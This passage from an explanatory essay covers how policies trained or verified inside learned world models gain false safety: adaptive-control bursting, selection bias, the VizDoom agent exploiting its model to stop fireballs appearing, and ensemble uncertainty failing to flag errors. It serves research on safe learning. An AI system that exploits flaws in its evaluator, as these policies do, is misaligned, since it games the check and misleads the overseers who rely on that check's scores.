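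Control engineers call such episodes *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) linked them to missing variation in the signals. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (1997), Tsakalis constructed an example in which a controller adjusts its own gains to make an output follow a reference signal. For 85 time units the reference signal is weak, and a small disturbance pushes the output back towards zero. The adjustment rule cannot distinguish this push from the system's own behaviour and compensates for it, moving the feedback gain from about −1 to about 4. For the next 15 time units the disturbance is absent and the reference signal is strong. With a gain of 4 the loop is unstable, and the output shoots up until the gains readjust. The bursts recur throughout the simulation. According to Tsakalis, a smaller disturbance produces bursts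 of essentially the same size after a longer drift.

A monitor that raises an alarm when predictions go wrong would therefore give little warning, since the error stays small while the parameters drift. Tsakalis tested two countermeasures. A *dead zone* stops all adjustment while the error is below a threshold. It made the bursts considerably smaller, but the controller followed strong reference signals less accurately. The other method tracks which parameter values are compatible with the data and a known bound on the disturbance, and keeps the parameters within that set. It suppressed later bursts without the loss of accuracy, but the first burst was as large as before because the early data ruled out so little. When the simulation began with the strong signal instead, there was no large first burst, but the final set of possible parameters was much larger, which suggests that data from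 the burst had helped narrow the set in the first case.

### Noise, probing and optimism

The standard cure is to take some actions that the policy would not have chosen. Engineers often add a small random signal, called *dither*, to every action. With u = −0.5x + e, where e is random noise, the cart's next state is

x′ = (a − 0.5b)x + be + disturbance,

and the response to e reveals b. If the noise is one tenth as large as the disturbance (in standard deviations), it raises the variance of the cart's position by only 1%. But estimating b with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps, and with half the noise it takes four times as many.

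This trade-off is worthwhile for the cart, but less so for systems that respond differently in different states, since the noise must then occur in every region that matters. If the robot tries a different action on one in ten of its visits to the ledge, it does so once in 10,000 crossings, or about every 100 days at 100 crossings a day. Small variations also don't reveal the effects of large ones. For example, nudging the steering by a degree doesn't show what happens in an emergency stop. Finally, the noise changes the policy, so a proof about the version without noise does not apply while the noisy version is collecting data.

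The alternative is to interrupt the policy occasionally with a quite different action. Turning the cart's motor off for one step reveals *a* directly, except for the error added by the disturbance. Campi and Kumar note that such perturbations must be small or rare enough not to add to the long-run average cost. This criterion suits a factory that wants to save energy, but it is a poor one for safety because a single crash has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

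*Regret* is the total performance a controller loses compared with one that knew the system from the start, and it also has a lower limit. Liu studies how the worst-case regret over systems close to a known one must grow with the number of steps T. If some invisible change would alter the optimal controller, regret grows like √T even for the best possible learning method. If no invisible change would alter it, regret needs to grow no faster than log T. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, although each is multiplied by a constant that depends on the system. These results don't cover failures such as a robot falling off a ledge, because they assume that the system can recover from a bad step with a finite loss.

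A third remedy, *cost-biased estimation*, gets its variation from the fitted model. Campi and Kumar start from the observation that ordinary least squares tends to settle on models that are too pessimistic about cost. In the limit, the model and the real system behave identically under the current policy, so the policy costs the same in both. For the model this cost is the lowest possible, while for the real system a better policy may exist. The model's optimal cost is therefore at least as high as the real one. To counteract this tendency, they minimise

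squared prediction error + μₜ × (optimal cost in the model),

where the weight μₜ grows without limit but more slowly than log t. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, credit Kumar and Becker with this idea, which dates from 1982. Among models that fit about equally well, the estimator picks one in which control is cheap, and the controller then acts on it. If the model is wrong, the new data contradict it. Campi and Kumar prove that the long-run average cost equals that of a controller that knew the system.

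Suppose the cart's cost at each step is x² + u². Of all the models that fit the original runs, the method picks the one with the lowest optimal cost, a = 0 and b = −1, in which the cart returns to the centre by itself in a single step. The best policy in this model is to switch the motor off. The real cart then stays where it is, apart from disturbances, which contradicts the model, and the combined data give the right values. If the real values had been a = 1.5 and b = 2, the original runs would have been the same, and so would the method's choice. With the motor off, the cart's distance from the centre would then have grown by half at every step. Campi and Kumar acknowledge that the loop may be unstable at some steps. They show that these steps are too rare to spoil the long-run average, but this again does not limit the damage done in one of them.

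A pessimistic controller, by contrast, always prepares for the worst model compatible with the data, so it may never take the actions that would rule that model out. Keskin and Zeevi propose a method that avoids deliberate experiments by discarding old observations, and they prove that it prevents incomplete learning in a fairly general class of problems. But estimates based on fewer observations are noisier, so the controls vary more, which poses much the same risks to a physical system as dither.

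Knowledge from outside the runs can replace some of the experiments. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) notes that closed-loop data may be enough if the effect of the action is already known. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) cites a matching result for linear systems, that logarithmic regret is attainable if B is known and the learner starts with a stabilising controller. For the cart, an engineer could measure the motor on a test bench, find b = 1, and calculate a = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 from the existing runs, without any risky pushes on the track. An error of 0.1 in the bench measurement would shift a by 0.05. If the motor behaves differently once mounted on the cart, the fitted a will be wrong, but the model will still match every recorded run.

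## How does choosing a policy inside the model produce false safety?

The cart's developers could not tell the true model from many wrong ones. This did no harm while the original policy stayed in place, because all those models predicted its behaviour correctly. It becomes a problem when developers use the model to choose a policy. An optimiser compares many policies by their computed results and keeps the one that looks best. A policy can look best because it is good or because the model is wrong in its favour, and developers cannot tell which from the computed result.

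In the ledge example, the fitted model assigns zero probability to the robot falling from the ledge. Suppose the ledge is also the shortest way across, and the model correctly predicts which steering command leads onto it. Training for speed inside the model then produces a policy that takes the ledge on every crossing. A model checker still computes a failure probability of zero, but the real probability has risen from 0.0005 to 0.5. At 100 crossings a day, the robot now falls 50 times a day instead of once every 20 days. The model is no worse than before, but its error on the ledge mattered little when the robot was rarely there, and training made those visits a thousand times as frequent.

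### Selection favours lucky errors

Small errors are enough to produce this effect. Suppose 100 policies each fail in 2% of real runs, and the model's estimates of their failure rates have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the policy that looks safest will seem to fail in only about 0.75% of runs. This is called the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the prize.

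Searching for a policy that passes verification has the same effect, even if nobody is maximising a score. Suppose developers try 1,000 policies, of which 10 are safe, and the model wrongly shows 2% of the unsafe ones as safe. Even a model checker that makes no mistakes will pass the 10 safe policies and about 20 unsafe ones, so about two thirds of the proofs are for policies that are unsafe in reality. That share grows as safe policies get rarer.

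Developers rarely choose candidate policies at random. When verification fails, they change the policy to avoid the counterexample. Each counterexample comes from a state where the model predicts danger, so these changes move the policy towards states where the model predicts none. Some of those states are safe, but others are dangerous in ways the data doesn't show.

### The VizDoom experiment

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports that researchers wrote about "exploiting" a model's uncertain regions in the 1990s, but that "model exploitation" became a set phrase only after two papers, from 2018 and 2019. In the first, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game.

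The game was a task in VizDoom, a research version of Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent dodges left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded games in which the agent acted at random. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. They then evolved a small controller with 1,088 parameters inside this model, favouring variants that survived longest, and tested it in the real game.

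The model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly it picks among them. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely frame. The scores below are averages, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
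| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The scores in the table measure survival time, so they can be read as a safety result. At the lowest temperature, the agent survived for 99% of the maximum time in the model but only 9% in the game. Random actions score 210 in the game, slightly better than the agent did after training in the model.

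In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the agent had learned to move in a way that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. These tricks are model exploitation in the full sense, and they were easier to find because the controller received the model's internal memory as an input. A different failure occurred at a temperature of 0.10. The monsters didn't shoot no matter what the agent did, because the model never switched to the less likely outcome in which a fireball appears. Any policy would have looked safe there, so the optimiser had nothing to exploit or learn from.

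More randomness helped up to a point. At 1.00, where the model used its own fitted probabilities, it still overstated survival by about a third. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. Only scores in the real game, not anything inside the model, showed that 1.15 was the right setting.

### What has followed

Ha and Schmidhuber expected that harder tasks would need repeated rounds of data collection, and much of the later work has used them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined runs in a latent model, and how DayDreamer applied the approach to physical robots, updating the model with new experience from the latest policy. Other systems rely mainly on recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* reports that Dreamer 4 trained a Minecraft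 agent inside a video model learned largely offline.

Better models still have this problem. *WoVR* (2026) shows a robot policy grasping an object successfully in a video model but failing with the same grasp in reality.

The clearest recent case is *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), which describes a policy trained on long imagined runs of a game with ten heroes in two teams. Further training cut the policy's real win rate to almost zero within a handful of updates at every learning rate tried, while its results inside the model improved steadily. In real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting, and no measurement taken inside the model showed this. The model was well calibrated on its training data, but on games the policy played, it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. Retraining the model on the policy's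 own games raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (uncertainty interval 3.5 to 14.7).

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea into a definition. Write J(π) for a policy's value in the real environment, meaning its average total discounted reward, and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

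J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A model is exploitable in this sense when one policy is really better than another but looks worse in the model. Only the order matters, so a model that overstates every policy's value by the same amount is not exploitable.

The main theorem says that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable, under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
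- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies whose action probabilities are slightly different.
- Neither the environment nor the model gives every policy the same value.
- The model does not rank all the policies exactly as the environment does, ties included.

The theorem implies that if a model ranks policies incorrectly at all, it reverses the order of at least one pair. The model therefore cannot err only by treating unequal policies as equal, which would be fairly harmless.

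The proof is based on how a policy's value changes when its action probabilities change slightly. For each policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest, and one raises the model's value fastest. If these directions differ, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other. Making that adjustment and its opposite gives a reversed pair, two policies that the two values rank in opposite order. If the directions agree for every policy in the region, the two rankings must be identical everywhere, which the last condition excludes.

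Searching only among good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem applies to the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best value. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies. However, the theorem does not establish how large the reversal is. The pair in the proof can be two almost identical policies whose values differ by a trivial amount.

A finite set of policies, such as ten versions saved during training, contains no open subset, so the theorem does not apply. But even with only two policies, the one that scores higher in the model can score lower in reality. If the robot earns one point for reaching the far side and loses 0.1 for taking the longer way, the careful policy earns about 0.9 in both the model and reality, while the ledge policy earns 1 in the model and 0.5 in reality.

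For *reward hacking*, the related problem of optimising a wrong reward, a theorem guarantees that for finite sets of policies, under mild conditions, some reward function ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions do not guarantee a world model with this property. Its counterexample has two states and three policies, one of which earns the reward at every step, one never, and one in between. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so this set is safe from exploitation. The counterexample shows only that finiteness does not guarantee a model that changes the ranking without reversing a pair, and the paper leaves open which conditions would.

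*GroundedDream* (2026) ran several versions of a robot policy in learned models and in a conventional simulator, from matching starting positions. Two of the learned models overestimated success, most of all for the weaker versions. This made the versions look more alike than they were, and smaller gaps make it easier for other errors to reverse their ranking.

### How long a horizon is safe?

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also asks when a model can be wrong by more than a tolerance ε in both directions at once, so that π is really better by more than ε but looks worse by more than ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next state, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Such a reversal is impossible on any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most

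H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the square root is √4,000, or about 63.2, so H = ½ · (2 + 63.2) ≈ 32.6 steps. The highest possible value at that horizon is 32.6, so the tolerated reversal is about 3% of that maximum.

By the tight version of the simulation lemma, a policy's real and computed values differ by at most B, which depends on δ and the horizon. If the model ranks one policy above another by more than ε, but the real ranking is the opposite by more than ε, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. This can't happen while B is at most ε, so solving B = ε for the horizon gives the formula. A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which here is 31.6.

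Safety is not guaranteed at any longer horizon. In the paper's example, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state and the other makes it leave that state forever with probability δ, but the model swaps the two actions' effects.

With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A horizon of 100 steps requires a model whose largest error is about one in 10,000, and a horizon of 1,000 steps requires about one in a million. For the ledge model, δ is at least 0.5, so the safe horizon is at most 2.4 steps.

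### From rewards to failure probabilities

These results carry over to safety in the same way as the simulation lemma: if every step after a permanent failure earns a reward of 1, the value divided by the effective horizon is the failure probability. In the worked example, a reversal of 1 in value is a reversal of 1/32.6, or about 3.1 percentage points, in failure probability. For a tolerated reversal of p in failure probability, the same derivation gives a safe horizon of

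1 + p/((1 − p)δ).

| Largest model error, δ | Safe horizon for a reversal of 1 in value | Safe horizon for a reversal of one percentage point in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 102 |
| 0.00001 | 317 | 1,011 |

A safety specification usually sets a threshold, though, and a model can rank policies in the wrong order and still be right about which ones meet it. Suppose two policies actually fail with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002, and the model swaps the two numbers. If the specification allows a failure probability of up to 0.01, both policies pass in the model and in reality.

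A model can also produce false safety without being exploitable. If it computes one tenth of the real failure probability for every policy, it ranks them all correctly, so it is not exploitable. But a policy that fails 20% of the time will seem to fail 2% of the time and pass a 5% threshold. The ledge model is an extreme case. If only failure counts, it gives every policy the same value, zero, so the theorem's third condition excludes it. It cannot reverse a ranking by safety because it does not rank policies by safety at all, yet it certifies every policy.

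Reversals matter when developers use the model to pick the safest policy or to trade safety against speed. When developers check whether the failure probability is below a threshold, the gap between the computed and real probabilities matters instead, and the bound B limits this too. With δ = 0.001 and an effective horizon of 32.6, the real failure probability may be up to 3.1 percentage points higher than the computed one. So even if the computed probability is zero, this argument alone doesn't establish that the policy fails less than 3% of the time.

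### Choosing among tested policies

Selection can produce false safety without any world model. Suppose that 100 policies each fail in 2% of real runs, and that developers give each one 200 independent test runs. A particular policy gets through without a failure with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The probability that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83%.

The developers pick a policy with a clean record and apply the usual formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/200), which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate with supposed 95% confidence. The bound is false because the policy fails 2% of the time. This procedure produces such a false bound in 83% of cases instead of the nominal 5%.

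A simple correction divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the 100 candidates. Each bound then has to hold with 99.95% confidence, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.0005^(1/200), or about 3.7%. This bound is correct here and remains valid however the developers choose among the 100. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, and for a million policies it would be about 8%.

Training searches a far larger space than any list of candidates. If each of the VizDoom controller's 1,088 parameters takes 32 bits, there are 2³⁴⁸¹⁶ possible controllers. A 1.5% bound covering all of them would require about 1.6 million runs without a failure.

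Choosing a policy first and testing it afterwards usually takes fewer runs. If the developers test the chosen policy on 200 new runs, the ordinary 1.5% bound is valid again, and a policy that fails 2% of the time has only a 1.8% chance of completing them all without a failure. This works only once, because if the policy fails and the developers keep adjusting and retesting it until a version passes, every version counts as a candidate. Reusing a fixed set of 200 starting positions is worse, since the changes can end up fitting those positions.

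If a policy did well in a real test by luck, new runs can reveal it, because the luck doesn't carry over. New runs inside a world model don't help in this way, because the model's errors are the same in every rollout.

### Small gaps and attempts at repair

Optimising in a model doesn't always lead to large errors in predicted return. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) plan by adjusting a learned policy's actions inside a world model, carrying out the first action and then planning again. On the task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, they compared predicted with actual returns for three trained agents, with ten episodes each, and found only small differences. They suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning explain this.

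The planner also did very little optimisation. For this task it considered five candidate action sequences of 15 steps and improved each once. That takes 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same comparison. In other experiments, Spieler and Behnke found that longer horizons or more rounds of optimisation sometimes made performance worse, possibly because the model was inaccurate. A small gap in average return on one task is also weak evidence about rare failures.

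Some methods keep longer plans but stop them where the model seems unreliable. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) trains several models and ends an imagined run as soon as their predictions differ by more than a set amount. On a simulated robot arm, planning with this cut-off beat the original policy when the arm's mechanics changed. Without the cut-off, planning did worse than not planning at all. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for each group of imagined actions using a score for how much of the video looks hallucinated, and WoVR starts its imagined runs from selected frames so that errors have less time to build up. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that any such filter throws away useful experience if it is too strict and lets in states that the model cannot predict if it is too loose.

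The alternative is to repair the model. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot world models that hardly distinguish failure from success. On a set of simulated tasks, the original model's average scores for the two differed by 0.002. Retraining it with 140 new failures of a policy raised the difference to 0.014. Retraining it instead with 140 failures made by replaying successful demonstrations and disturbing the actions partway through raised the difference to 0.124. This suggests that a policy's own failures may not be the most useful for retraining. But the test runs were also disturbed demonstrations, which favours the second method, and the paper warns against concluding that policy failures are ineffective in general.

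*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using human feedback to correct the model without collecting new runs. The method looks for states where several copies of the model disagree, generates imagined moves from those states, and asks people which of two moves is more realistic. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred move more probable. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success might prefer an imagined run in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall, and so reinforce the error.

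In maze experiments, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% on a 10 × 10 grid and from 87.9% to 94.9% on a 20 × 20 grid. When the questions were about randomly chosen states, the share was 93.2% on both grids. The answers came from a program with access to the true next state, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but they did not test whether a newly optimised policy could still exploit the repaired model.

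The remaining errors could be enough for that. In a deterministic maze, a single wall that the agent can pass through only in the model makes δ equal to 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps for ε = 1. People would probably spot that error if the method showed it to them. The error at the ledge is harder to spot, because a robot that recovers and a robot that falls both look realistic, and the model is wrong about how often each happens.

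## Can a world model report where it is unreliable?

A person watching imagined runs is unlikely to notice that the ledge model is wrong, so an automatic warning would be useful. Many developers therefore have the model estimate how reliable each prediction is. If these estimates were dependable, a verifier could treat every doubtful state as dangerous, and the proof would rely only on the parts of the model that the data support.

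### Two kinds of uncertainty

The robot falls half the time it visits the ledge, and no amount of data would let the developers predict the outcome of its next visit. This randomness in the environment is *aleatoric uncertainty*. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. For example, after a single visit to the ledge, the developers cannot tell whether the probability of falling is 0 or 0.9.

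Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the model may be wrong. A model that gives even odds of a fall at the ledge cannot predict the outcome of the next visit, but its odds are exactly right. Wang and colleagues note that outcomes in a random environment remain uncertain even under a well-specified model. The fitted ledge model, by contrast, is overconfident, since it predicts recovery with certainty after one observation.

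### How an ensemble is trained and compared

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a single neural network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, several models trained separately on the same task. They typically start from different random parameters, and sometimes each gets a different sample of the data. Their predictions should be similar where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere.

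Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use a simple version. Each of K small networks learns to predict an encoding of the next observation from the current state and action by minimising the squared error. The disagreement is the variance of their predictions,

u(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where fₖ is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the average over all K.

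The prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome, so this measure excludes pure randomness. If a fair coin toss gives 0 or 1, every network with enough data predicts 0.5, and the disagreement disappears even though each toss is still unpredictable.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses an ensemble in which each member predicts a whole distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the members' disagreement is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose one member gives a fall probability 1 and another gives a recovery probability 1. The averaged prediction gives each outcome probability 1/2, so its entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Each member's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both members instead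 give each outcome probability 1/2, both terms are 0.69 and the disagreement is zero.

The cart example shows how an ensemble can detect missing data. Runs of the policy u = −0.5x determine only the combination a − 0.5b = 0.5. Three copies of the linear model start from different values of a and b and learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Each copy ends at the model nearest its starting point among all those that fit the data. The last three columns of the table show the factor by which the cart's distance from the centre changes at each step.

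| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Original policy, u = −0.5x | Dead actuator, u = 0 | Stronger policy, u = −2.2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.52 |
| Real cart | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.2 |

The three models agree about the policy that supplied the data and disagree about the other two cases, so their disagreement correctly marks where they are unreliable. But in both of those cases the true factor lies outside the range of their predictions, and all three predict that the cart settles down under the stronger policy, when it actually swings ever more widely. Disagreement can therefore show that data are missing, but it doesn't limit how wrong the predictions are. It also depends on the models' starting values, since three copies that all started at (0, 0) would have ended up identical.

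An ensemble gives no useful warning on the ledge. Suppose we fit each member to a *bootstrap sample*, 1,000 crossings drawn at random from the record with repeats allowed. About 63% of such samples contain the one crossing that reached the ledge, and every member fitted to one of them predicts certain recovery, because the record contains no falls to resample. The other members have no data about the ledge. A count of visits to each state would have been a better warning here, but exact states almost never repeat for a neural network that works from camera images.

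### What a dependable estimate would be worth

The error calculation for an unchanged policy also works with the model and the real environment exchanged. Let N̂(s, a) be the average number of times per run that the policy takes action a in state s in the model. Suppose that u(s, a) is never smaller than the total variation distance between the real and predicted next state, at least wherever the policy goes in the model. If every run eventually ends, then

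real failure probability ≤ computed failure probability + Σ N̂(s, a) · u(s, a).

A verifier can compute the right-hand side without running the robot, even for a policy that supplied none of the data. The policy that learned in the model to cross by the ledge every time has a computed failure probability of 0. With u = 0.5 on the ledge, the bound becomes 0.5, which is the policy's real failure probability. If the ensemble's members all predict recovery, u is 0 and the bound wrongly stays at 0.

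Two methods from 2020 brought this idea into reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. As Khan and Šiljak describe in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate u from the reward r, so the policy trains on r − λu, where λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL ends an imagined run in a penalty state when the ensemble's disagreement indicates that the model is outside the range of its training data. Both methods used low-dimensional states, such as positions and speeds, and aimed at high average reward.

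For safety, MOReL's rule amounts to counting unfamiliar states as failures. If the model is accurate everywhere else, the computed failure probability is an upper bound on the real one. Counting the ledge as unfamiliar would give the original policy a computed failure probability of 0.001, which is twice the real value and a valid bound, apart from sampling error. But the rule helps only if the uncertainty estimate identifies the ledge as unfamiliar. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper on a later method, COMBO, reported settings in which explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance.

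Researchers still use variants of both methods. Liu and colleagues discard an imagined run if too many of its steps have unusually high disagreement, and they also reward the agent for exploring uncertain states. In a driving simulator, their agent covered 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, the system they built on. But its crash intensity (lower is better) was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. Crash intensity per metre was about the same for both agents, so the method helped the agent drive farther but not noticeably more safely.

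### Treating uncertain states as unsafe

Seo and colleagues apply the idea to a safety filter, which overrides a policy's action when it predicts danger. An ordinary latent safety filter learns from runs imagined by the world model how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failing. When the predicted safety margin gets too small, a fallback policy takes over. Because the filter learns from imagined runs, errors in the world model can make it overconfident. In one simulation, the training data contained no runs in which a car entered a certain danger zone. When the car entered that zone in an imagined run, the model moved it instantly to a safe place.

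Their filter, UNISafe, changes what counts as a failure. Let ℓ(z) be a learned safety margin that is negative when the latent state z shows a known failure, such as a toppled tower. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. It is negative in known failures and also whenever the disagreement u exceeds ε. The filter thus learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot stops.

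The disagreement has to depend on both the state and the action. In the car simulation, a detector that used only the predicted next state did much worse, because the model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations.

Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 720 runs of a real robot arm playing Jenga, 90 of which ended in failure, and then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. With the ordinary filter, 82% of the replays still failed, compared with 8% with UNISafe. In a simulated task where the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with UNISafe. However, UNISafe left more runs unfinished, 8% instead of 1%.

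The method helps most when the data contain few failures. In another version of the car simulation, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 careful runs with varying numbers of random ones. With no random runs, the ordinary filter distinguished safe from unsafe states no better than guessing (a balanced accuracy of 0.50), while UNISafe scored 0.84. With 500 random runs, which brought failures to about 7% of the dataset, both scored 0.97.

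Treating uncertainty as failure also worked much better than only penalizing it. Seo and colleagues trained a policy for the block task with LOMPO, a version of MOPO for latent models. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, probably because a penalized action can still be chosen if its reward is high enough, whereas a filter overrides it.

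None of these results is a proof. UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar transitions but not on how often it misses dangerous ones. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be wrong about a transition that the filter classifies as familiar.

### Imagined runs that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement among an ensemble's one-step predictions can miss errors that build up over a run. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this with the type of latent model used in the Dreamer systems. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forward. For each task, they trained the system five times and gave each world model an ensemble of five one-step predictors.

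They picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest from each trained model's runs. From each state, they ran the policy for 50 steps inside the model, repeated its actions in the simulator, and compared the body positions.

The error grew during imagined runs from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low after familiar starts. After unfamiliar ones it was high at first but soon fell to the same level, even though the predicted body was moving further from its real position. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a tendency of the model to move imagined runs into well-covered parts of latent space. The members agree about each further step there because it is routine, but the real robot would be somewhere else.

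The familiar regions also seem to have high rewards, because much of the data comes from a policy that does well. In imagined runs from 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the model predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. When the model received a real observation at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. If a policy's data consists mostly of safe runs, the same drift could carry an imagined run away from danger, and a verifier would count the run as safe.

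By contrast, an ensemble that predicted physical states made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement grew, so the error was easy to notice. That comparison used one example task, and the evidence for an attractor comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, which Berger and colleagues present as observations, not definitive findings. The attractor may also be specific to the type of latent model they tested. Khan and Šiljak did not find one in a latent model of a different design. Disagreement in that model kept rising over 50 steps, but it became much worse at identifying the largest errors.

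### Random actions and a slippery floor

How well disagreement indicates error also depends on where the actions come from. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) measured the rank correlation ρ between disagreement and prediction error, which is 1 if both rank the predictions in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Five predictors of a simulated cheetah shared one fixed image encoder. When the states and actions came from the task policy, ρ was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions, it was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement gave practically no information about the error.

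The first result resembles the case where the policy is unchanged, and the second resembles the case where it has changed, which is when developers most need a warning. But the drop was not universal, as disagreement still ranked the errors of two other kinds of world model with ρ = 0.776 and 0.417 on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations. Vakalis also tried adding a score for distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking for the five original predictors but slightly worsened it for both of the other kinds.

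Khan and Šiljak tested what happens when the environment changes. Their task, Push-T, is a simulation in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three predictors learned to forecast the output of a fixed image encoder, and a separate readout translated the forecasts into block positions so the error could be measured in pixels. Each of 200 runs had a twin with the same start and actions, but in the twin the environment changed partway through. The figures below compare each run with its twin.

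| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm tuned to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was in full view, disagreement was 26% below normal. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did.

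These tests changed the environment but not how actions were chosen. In a separate test with unfamiliar actions, the physical error was 2.6 times as large after ten imagined steps, while disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. Disagreement increased with the error, but it was a weak warning.

### Why the members share blind spots

Khan and Šiljak also found out why the slippery floor had so little effect. The predictors evidently used what was in the camera frames but hardly any information about movement. Each predictor receives the last three frames, so it could work out how the block is moving. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%, although the block was sliding. When they took the older frames from a different run instead, the error rose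 by between 6% and 65%.

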